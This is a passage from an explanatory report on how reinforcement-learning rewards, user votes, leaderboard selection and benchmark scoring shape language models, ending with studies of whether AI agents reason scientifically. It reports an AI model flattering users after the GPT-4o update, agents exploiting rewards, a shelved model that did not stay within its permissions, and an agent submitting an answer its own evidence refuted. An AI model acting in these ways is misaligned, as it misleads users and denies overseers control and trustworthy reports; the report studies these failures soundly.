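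The model's answers also grew from short solutions to ones of hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of these behaviours or rewarded them directly.

This is good evidence that training for correct answers changes how a model reasons. Checking one's work and looking for an alternative are part of scientific reasoning, and the model did both more often when rewarded for correct final answers. But every problem had a definite answer and included the information needed to reach it. The model did not have to decide what was worth investigating, or what to believe when two experiments gave conflicting results.

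R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same passage, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was limited at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, followed by more reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning and a final stage that included rewards for helpfulness and safety. One of the new rewards was the proportion of words in the intended language. It slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

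DeepSeek kept the role of preferences small in this recipe. It trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, none of them to reasoning problems. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than a person, judged which answer in each pair was better. The researchers made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, to avoid teaching a preference for long ones. During training, the reward model scored only the final summary that the user reads, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because the model could start to exploit them if they were used for longer.

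Checks on correct answers therefore did most to form R1's reasoning, while preferences mainly affected how it presented the result.

### What current recipes reward

Within months of R1's release, many groups tried to reproduce it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys their work. Most of the projects it compares rewarded accuracy and format, while a few rewarded accuracy alone, or accuracy and length.

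Newer recipes cover a wider range of tasks. The table shows the rewards that developers describe for four models whose methods they have published.

| Model | Checked by a program | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Answers in mathematics and logic, tests of code, format, language | Helpfulness and safety, using learned reward models |
| *Kimi K2* (2025) | Tasks with verifiable outcomes | The model's own answers to open-ended tasks, using rubrics |
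| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | Tasks that are easy to verify, using rules or test cases | Tasks that are hard to verify, using rubrics |
| *AgentOmnia* (2026) | Format and final answers in agent tasks | Decisions made during agent tasks, using rubrics |

The main change is in how developers reward answers that a program can't check. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the conventional reward model with the language model being trained. This model uses a rubric to reason about each answer before scoring it, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Because the model learns partly from its own assessments, it is important to know whether its judgements and answers share the same mistakes.

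To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own prompts and rewards. A single new model then writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialists would give each next token. This model receives no reward in this step, but it learns what the specialists learned from their rewards.

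V4's highest reasoning setting also includes a hidden instruction to test its logic against difficult cases and to write down the alternatives it considered and the hypotheses it rejected. This is close to a description of scientific reasoning. But the instruction doesn't reward the model for rejecting the right hypotheses, and a model can comply by listing a few weak alternatives.

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are now a large part of this work. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on demonstrations of tool use in simulated and real environments. Its successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters and also goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining. *AgentOmnia* checks each attempt at a task with a rule, a rubric or both, and converts the result into a 0 or a 1.

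Agent tasks are closer to research than exam questions are, since the model has to act, look at the result and decide what to do next. They are also harder to reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, describes exploiting the reward as the common failure. It distinguishes two requirements for a trustworthy reward: the record that the checker scores must match what the agent did, and the evidence the agent used must be sound. An agent that accurately reports an outdated fact from an old copy of a web page meets the first requirement but not the second.

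Developers rarely want only correct answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* mentions style, consistency and the length of the reasoning or answer as further targets, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi. DeepSeek penalises length to different degrees in V4's three reasoning settings. These extra targets can bring back some side effects of preference training. For example, the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues made a model more confident and less accurate.

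We know much less about the most widely used models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long reports on how their models behave in tests, and say in general terms that they use reinforcement learning. They don't publish the training tasks, the code that computes the rewards or the weight of each reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model's training concerns scientific work. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that even when a developer publishes a model, the reward function is often the part a reviewer still can't audit.

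The published recipes also reward programming, tool use and open-ended work, so they don't support the claim that fine-tuning optimises only politeness and test performance. None of the rewards in the table is specifically for forming or revising hypotheses, although a rubric could include both.

### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They usually approach the question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then:

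pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's score on a test is its average success rate across the problems. For example, a test might have two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
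| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the untrained one when each gets a single attempt. The untrained model scores much higher with a hundred attempts, because it will probably solve the second problem at least once. Most published scores are based on one attempt, as in the first row, so readers could not tell from them what the model had lost in training.

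Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their pretrained versions when given one or a few attempts, but the pretrained versions caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that training has mostly moved probability towards solutions the model could already find.

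One objection is that a model can succeed by guessing when k is very large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning behind rare successes, and found that the pretrained models sometimes reached the answers to hard problems by valid steps.

The mathematics of RLHF helps to explain the result. With a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal solution to the penalised problem multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β. If the starting model is right once in 1,000 attempts, then at β = 8 the trained model is right about 75% of the time. No value of β helps if the starting model can never produce a right answer. GRPO has the same limitation in practice, because an answer that never appears in a group can't be rewarded.

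The same formula shows why "only reweighting" is a slightly misleading description. Raising the success rate from one in 1,000 to three in four makes a useless system useful, even though the model can't solve any problems that it couldn't already solve in principle.

The ideal solution would keep different right answers in the same proportions as before, because they all earn the same reward. In practice, training tends to reduce variety, because common ways of solving a problem appear in most groups and get repeated credit, while rare ones seldom appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites several studies in which training made answers more alike and lowered pass@k.

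### Gains from meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that training can draw out existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large gain.

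A random reward favours no answer over another on average. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to the clipping in GRPO, which in practice tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This Qwen model often worked through problems by writing something like a computer program, without running it, and it was more accurate when it did. During training, this habit rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

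Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the popular test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

So the experiment shows that a higher score after training is weak evidence that the model learned from the content of the reward. It doesn't show that correct rewards are pointless. Much of the early work on verifiable rewards used only Qwen models, and a study that reports gains for one family of models should at least compare those gains with the gains from random rewards.

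### Evidence for new abilities

Other experiments have found improvements that remain when models get many attempts at each problem. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Like DeepSeek, they periodically reset the reference model so that the KL penalty would not hold back training. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment did not directly test what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. The gains were larger on logic puzzles than on mathematics, which suggests that longer training helps most where a model starts with little relevant practice.

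*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that such results arise because training improves simple steps the model can already manage some of the time, which it can then combine into long solutions it could not produce before. For example, suppose a problem needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it will solve the hard problem 35% of the time.

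The earlier formula leaves out this possibility because it treats every prompt separately. In a real network, training on one problem changes the answers to others. A model may therefore improve on a problem it was never rewarded on, as long as it can earn rewards on simpler problems that use the same steps.

The choice of training problems is important. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that the problems which most require new ways of reasoning give standard training no signal, because every attempt fails. It argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its pretrained abilities.

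Whether the training teaches new abilities was still disputed in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says the question "remains debated" and takes a position between the two camps. Its subtitle describes reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions the pretrained model would not make. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A solution that appears six times in a million attempts would count as new in a test that allows 1,000 attempts but not in one that allows a billion. The experiments also differ in training length, range of tasks and starting model, so both sides may be right about the models they studied.

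In scientific work, the value of varied answers depends largely on whether anyone can recognise the right one. A chemist with a fast, cheap test for a new catalyst can try a hundred suggestions, so she would be better off with a model that offers a wide variety, even if most of them fail. A high pass@100, which means that at least one of 100 answers is likely to be right, is no use to a historian of disease who has ten rival explanations and no decisive test. She needs a good first answer and reasoning she can follow.

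## Choosing a version to release by test scores and user votes

Developers train many versions of a model, with different data, rewards and settings, and release the one that does best on their chosen measures. This selection is also a form of optimisation. If flattery raises a version's score with users, flattering versions are more likely to be released, even if no reward in training favoured flattery. Best-of-N selection optimises in the same way, but chooses between single replies instead of versions of the model.

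### What selection adds to a score

The version with the highest score is usually a good one, but it has usually been lucky too. Two formulas separate the two effects, assuming that both the versions' true quality and the test's random error follow a normal distribution:

measured lead = m · √(q² + e²)

real lead = m · q² / √(q² + e²)

Each lead is how far the winner is expected to be ahead of the average version. The standard deviation of true quality is q, and that of the random error is e. The multiplier m grows with the number of versions, from about 1.5 for ten to about 2.0 for 27. If q and e are both 10 points, the top-scoring of 27 versions is expected to lead the average by about 28 points on the test, but only about 14 of those points reflect higher true quality.

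A second test with new questions or new voters removes the part of the lead that came from luck. The other 14 points remain, but they are an advantage only on that measure. If the measure is approval by users who like flattery, part of the remaining lead may come from flattery.

Choosing one of 27 versions influences a model much less than reinforcement learning, which can adjust the model after millions of answers. But developers choose again for each part of the training recipe and each new release, so small effects can accumulate.

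### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update's training and the checks that failed to stop its release.

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one candidate. Reinforcement learning uses rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. The April candidate added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main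 reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User votes can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the sycophancy.

The formula for amplification shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores correcting a false belief 0.5 points above agreeing with it, while user votes score agreeing 1 point above correcting. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 20% of the time and that β is 4.

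| Weight on user votes | Weight on main reward | Combined gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −0.5 | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | −0.2 | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | +0.1 | 27% |

These numbers are illustrative. In the last row, the main reward still favours correction and has the larger weight, but user votes now outweigh it because they favour the alternative more strongly.

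OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the candidate. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The other checks gave mixed results.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
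| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers found its behaviour slightly "off" |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | No result |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly name sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

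The user trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If users vote for flattery, a model trained on their votes will flatter them and get their votes in the trial too. The testers' unease was the only evidence in the table that did not depend on users' approval or on an existing test.

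By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because users may stay satisfied with a flattering model for a long time. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to a source that approved of their conduct.

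In the longer account, OpenAI made promises that address the failure more directly. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try letting interested users test updates early, and to publish known limitations with each update.

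These accounts come from the company, which published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user votes. But the case shows that a developer can have a written rule against flattery, and a reward that restrains it, and still release a flattering model because users like it and it scores well on general tests.

### Ranking models by public vote

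Anyone can use Chatbot Arena to enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs the site, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means visitors should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time, and a lead of ten points means about 51%. A model can therefore gain or lose several places over a difference that few visitors would notice. The site is still in use, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists models added in October 2026.

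Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, corrected the scores for this by adding style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The strengths of the two models are s_A and s_B. Each z measures the difference between the answers in length, headers, bold text or lists, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z starts from the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. Fitting all the terms together estimates how strong each model would be if the answers had the same style.

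Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The corrected ranking isn't a pure measure of substance either. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so the formula may count some of the explanation's benefit as an effect of length. They suggest randomised trials to separate the two effects.

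Arena later extended the correction to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the tone of answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every category except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

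The definition of a neutral tone was "Calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion", which is how most scientists try to write. A developer who chose versions by these votes would have some incentive to avoid that tone. But the win rates compare answers that also differ in quality, so they don't show how often an enthusiastic rewrite would beat the same answer in a neutral tone.

### The Llama 4 version built for voters

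Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. That score put the experimental version second. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

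Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. When Arena corrected for length and formatting, the version dropped from second to fifth. It also fell when Arena corrected for emoji and tone.

Fifth is still far above 32nd, so the experimental version may have had other advantages that voters liked and the correction did not account for. Many score differences were also small, so ranking 32nd was not as bad as it sounds. The Decoder notes that Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same leaderboard.

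Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters (Willison, 2025). Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems with running the models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

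Arena's rules are now stricter. Its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they test before release is the same one they intend to publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. This stops developers from advertising one model and releasing another, but they can still tune the released model to win votes.

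### Private tests on the leaderboard

Meta had tried many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4's release. Google had tested ten between January and March. Arena let developers withhold the scores of versions they did not release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

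Two small trials tested how much a developer could gain by choosing the best result. In one, the same eight-billion-parameter model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. In the other, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical models were within the expected margin of error, which was about 20 points in each direction. The margins of the two larger versions also overlap slightly. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because random error is what makes private testing useful to a developer who can keep the better score.

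The size of the advantage is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. The criticism is fair because, in the formulas above, the winner's lead grows in proportion to the spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

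Fresh votes do remove luck. Arena also argued that any substantial remaining gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This argument holds if "better" means that visitors prefer the model, but some of what visitors preferred in Llama 4 was the length, formatting and emoji of its answers. Willison has a simpler objection to Arena's first reply. He argues that letting companies test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores encourages them to game the ranking.

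Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree less about access than they appear to. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that larger companies test more because they build more. Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from which models are counted as open. In the paper, fully open-source models receive 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

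Chatbot Arena data matter because a developer can train on them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times with different proportions of Chatbot Arena data. They tested each version on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts for which GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
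|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. In addition, 7.3% of the site's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so one month's data include some of the next month's test prompts.

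Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Chatbot Arena's, but training a model on Chatbot Arena data may not affect both in the same way. MMLU is also a narrow check. A model could become more useful for explaining a graph or debugging a program without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. The experiment shows that the ArenaHard score can improve greatly without the MMLU score improving, but it doesn't show that the improvement was worthless.

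### How scoring rules reward guessing

Tests with an answer key don't reward a model for pleasing voters, but their scoring rules can favour guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", as it does with the 1-or-0 rewards used in training.

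A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, that is three points. (The paper's text gives two, but its own formula gives three.)

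| Confidence | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Abstaining always scores zero. With a three-point penalty, a model that is 60% confident should abstain, since it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

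The scoring rule also affects which version a developer releases. Suppose two versions answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets six right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the second version wins by 76 to 70, and a developer who goes by the score will release it. If each wrong answer loses three points, the second version's 24 errors reduce its score to 4, while the first still scores 70. So without a penalty, a developer can succeed in training a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and then reject it because its test score is lower.

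Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (software repair), gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its criteria may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Three of the nine used a language model to mark at least some answers, so a convincing wrong answer might sometimes earn the point.

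"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks instead of creating more tests for hallucination, because a separate test has little influence if a dozen others reward guessing. It also recommends stating the penalty in the instructions, since a model, like a student in an exam, needs to know the penalty to decide whether to guess. India's engineering entrance exam has used such penalties, as did the American SAT in earlier years.

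Pretraining also causes some invented answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors can arise there even if the text contains no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Preference training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests explains why developers have little incentive to remove the rest. They base it on reasoning about how tests are scored and on the survey of benchmarks, and did not show how much models would improve if the scoring changed.

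Penalising wrong answers would suit scientific questions better than the present scoring rule, but it wouldn't reward everything a scientist should do when unsure. A researcher might propose an experiment, or explain which of two theories the evidence favours and by how much. A rule that scores answers only as "right", "wrong" or "I don't know" gives no credit for either.

### Mistakes in the tests

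A score can also be wrong because the marking is wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that when the company began to accept them, its overall score for Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 without any change to the model, while Maverick's rose from 49 to 50.

More serious faults have since emerged in tests of programming and mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that developers had long used to advertise their models. OpenAI deliberately chose 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the total would be faulty. OpenAI also found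 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, updated its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

Consistent marking errors do more harm than random ones, as with rewards in training. If a marking program accepts only one of several valid repairs, it favours a version of the model that has seen that repair before over one that worked out a different solution. The developer would then mistake memory for skill when choosing which version to release.

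### A release that OpenAI stopped

High scores do not always lead to a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4o, releasing it despite doubts about its behaviour. The company still relied on tests this time, but they measured whether the model kept to its permissions, and a poor result was enough to stop the release. A model that obeyed its limits but reasoned badly about evidence could still have passed.

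## Testing whether a model reasons scientifically

A scientist would need to know whether a model bases its conclusions on evidence before trusting it with a question that has no answer key. Comparing its answers with a key only shows whether they are correct. To test its reasoning, researchers need a standard for good scientific work and a way to examine how the model reached its answer.

### Five norms for scientific work

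*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) proposes five norms for AI systems used in science. The list is meant as a starting point for debate and is limited to fundamental science, where the aim is to understand something rather than only to predict or use it.

| Norm | What it requires | What one correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A chain of inference from evidence and earlier knowledge to the claim | Nothing, unless the reasoning comes with it |
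| Coherence | Agreement within the work and with established knowledge, with any conflict pointed out | That this answer agrees with the key |
| Verifiability | Results that others can check against nature and earlier findings | That someone could check this answer |
| Calibration | Accurate statements of uncertainty, carried through every stage of an analysis | Nothing, since calibration concerns many answers |
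| Intelligibility | An account of what drives the result, what would change it and where it stops applying | Nothing |

Thais and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the folded shapes of proteins. Its predictions are valuable, but they don't explain why a protein folds as it does. They think understanding includes being able to say why something happened and what would have happened under other conditions, so they wouldn't count even perfect prediction as doing science.

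Many useful instruments don't meet this demanding standard. For example, a biologist can plan an experiment around a predicted protein shape without knowing how the protein folds into it. The norms matter more when the model itself chooses the tests and draws the conclusions, because nobody else may have examined the steps in between.

Most of the norms describe finished work, whereas scientific reasoning is a process. Both matter when evidence contradicts a hypothesis. A researcher can revise the hypothesis or explain why the evidence is unreliable. Doing neither breaks the chain of inference and leaves the conflict unresolved.

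### Labelling the steps in an agent's work

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such failures in the records that agents leave. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a resistor network. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, was in between.

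The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model and run its tools. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning each time it uses a tool. The agents did well on procedures when they had guidance. On the broadest versions of the molecule and ion tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

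The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate test questions, and these estimates accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold. In their abstract, they attribute the 41.4% to the "base model", by which they mean the finished model inside the scaffold. All three models had already been fine-tuned, and the researchers did not test pretrained versions. The study therefore can't show whether fine-tuning caused, reduced or had no effect on the weaknesses they found.

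The researchers studied the reasoning in 626 traces from the ReAct runs. A trace is the full record of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. It then linked the steps, for example connecting a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A hypothesis with no link to any test counted as untested, and evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored.

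| Pattern found in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refutation led to a revised hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

### One chemistry task, step by step

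In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown molecule. Its tools included nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces a signal for each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms. The size of the signal shows how many hydrogens are in the group. The number of peaks in the signal is usually one more than the number of hydrogens on neighbouring carbon atoms.

1. The model proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group, which has two methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) attached to the same carbon atom.
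2. To test the idea, it simulated the NMR spectrum of that structure.
3. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens, as two methyl groups should produce. At almost the same position, the measured spectrum had a signal from only three.
4. The model noticed the difference and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester".
5. After checking the molecular formula, it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

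An isopropyl group has six methyl hydrogens by definition, so no error in the simulation could explain the missing three. The model also listed a signal with four peaks as key evidence for its answer, but four peaks normally mean three neighbouring hydrogens, which again points to one methyl group rather than two.

A score for the final structure would not show that the model had found the decisive evidence and then disregarded it. In another run, the same model retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures that included the correct one, but then began guessing structures one by one without working through the list.

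### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one piece of unused evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent had just a 5% chance of failing to use each observation, independently of the others, 64% of runs with 20 observations would still contain an unused one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The labelling instructions may also have raised the figure. They required Claude, as the labeller, to mark every tool result as evidence, which could include a message confirming that a file had been saved. This may be why ignored evidence was most common, at 82%, in the tasks that mainly required a known procedure, and why Claude, as the agent that made the most tool calls and performed best, had so much of it. The labeller also had to leave out any link it was unsure about, so an agent that used a result without saying so could be counted as ignoring it.

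We can't call the 26% for revision low without knowing how often the evidence refuted a hypothesis, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The 7% for several independent tests is more informative, because a single example anywhere in a trace was enough to count.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time. But they were reviewing labels Claude had already produced, which makes it easier to catch wrong labels than missing ones. Claude also labelled some of its own work. The main results include no rates for human chemists on the same tasks, and working scientists probably leave a few ideas untested and a few measurements unused too.

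Two other results don't depend on these labels. In the first, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate. On the molecule, ion and synthesis tasks, which required investigation, it rose only when agents received nearly the whole solution.

The researchers also measured reliability, defined as the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that five would all succeed would be 3%. On the molecule and ion tasks, the measured chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

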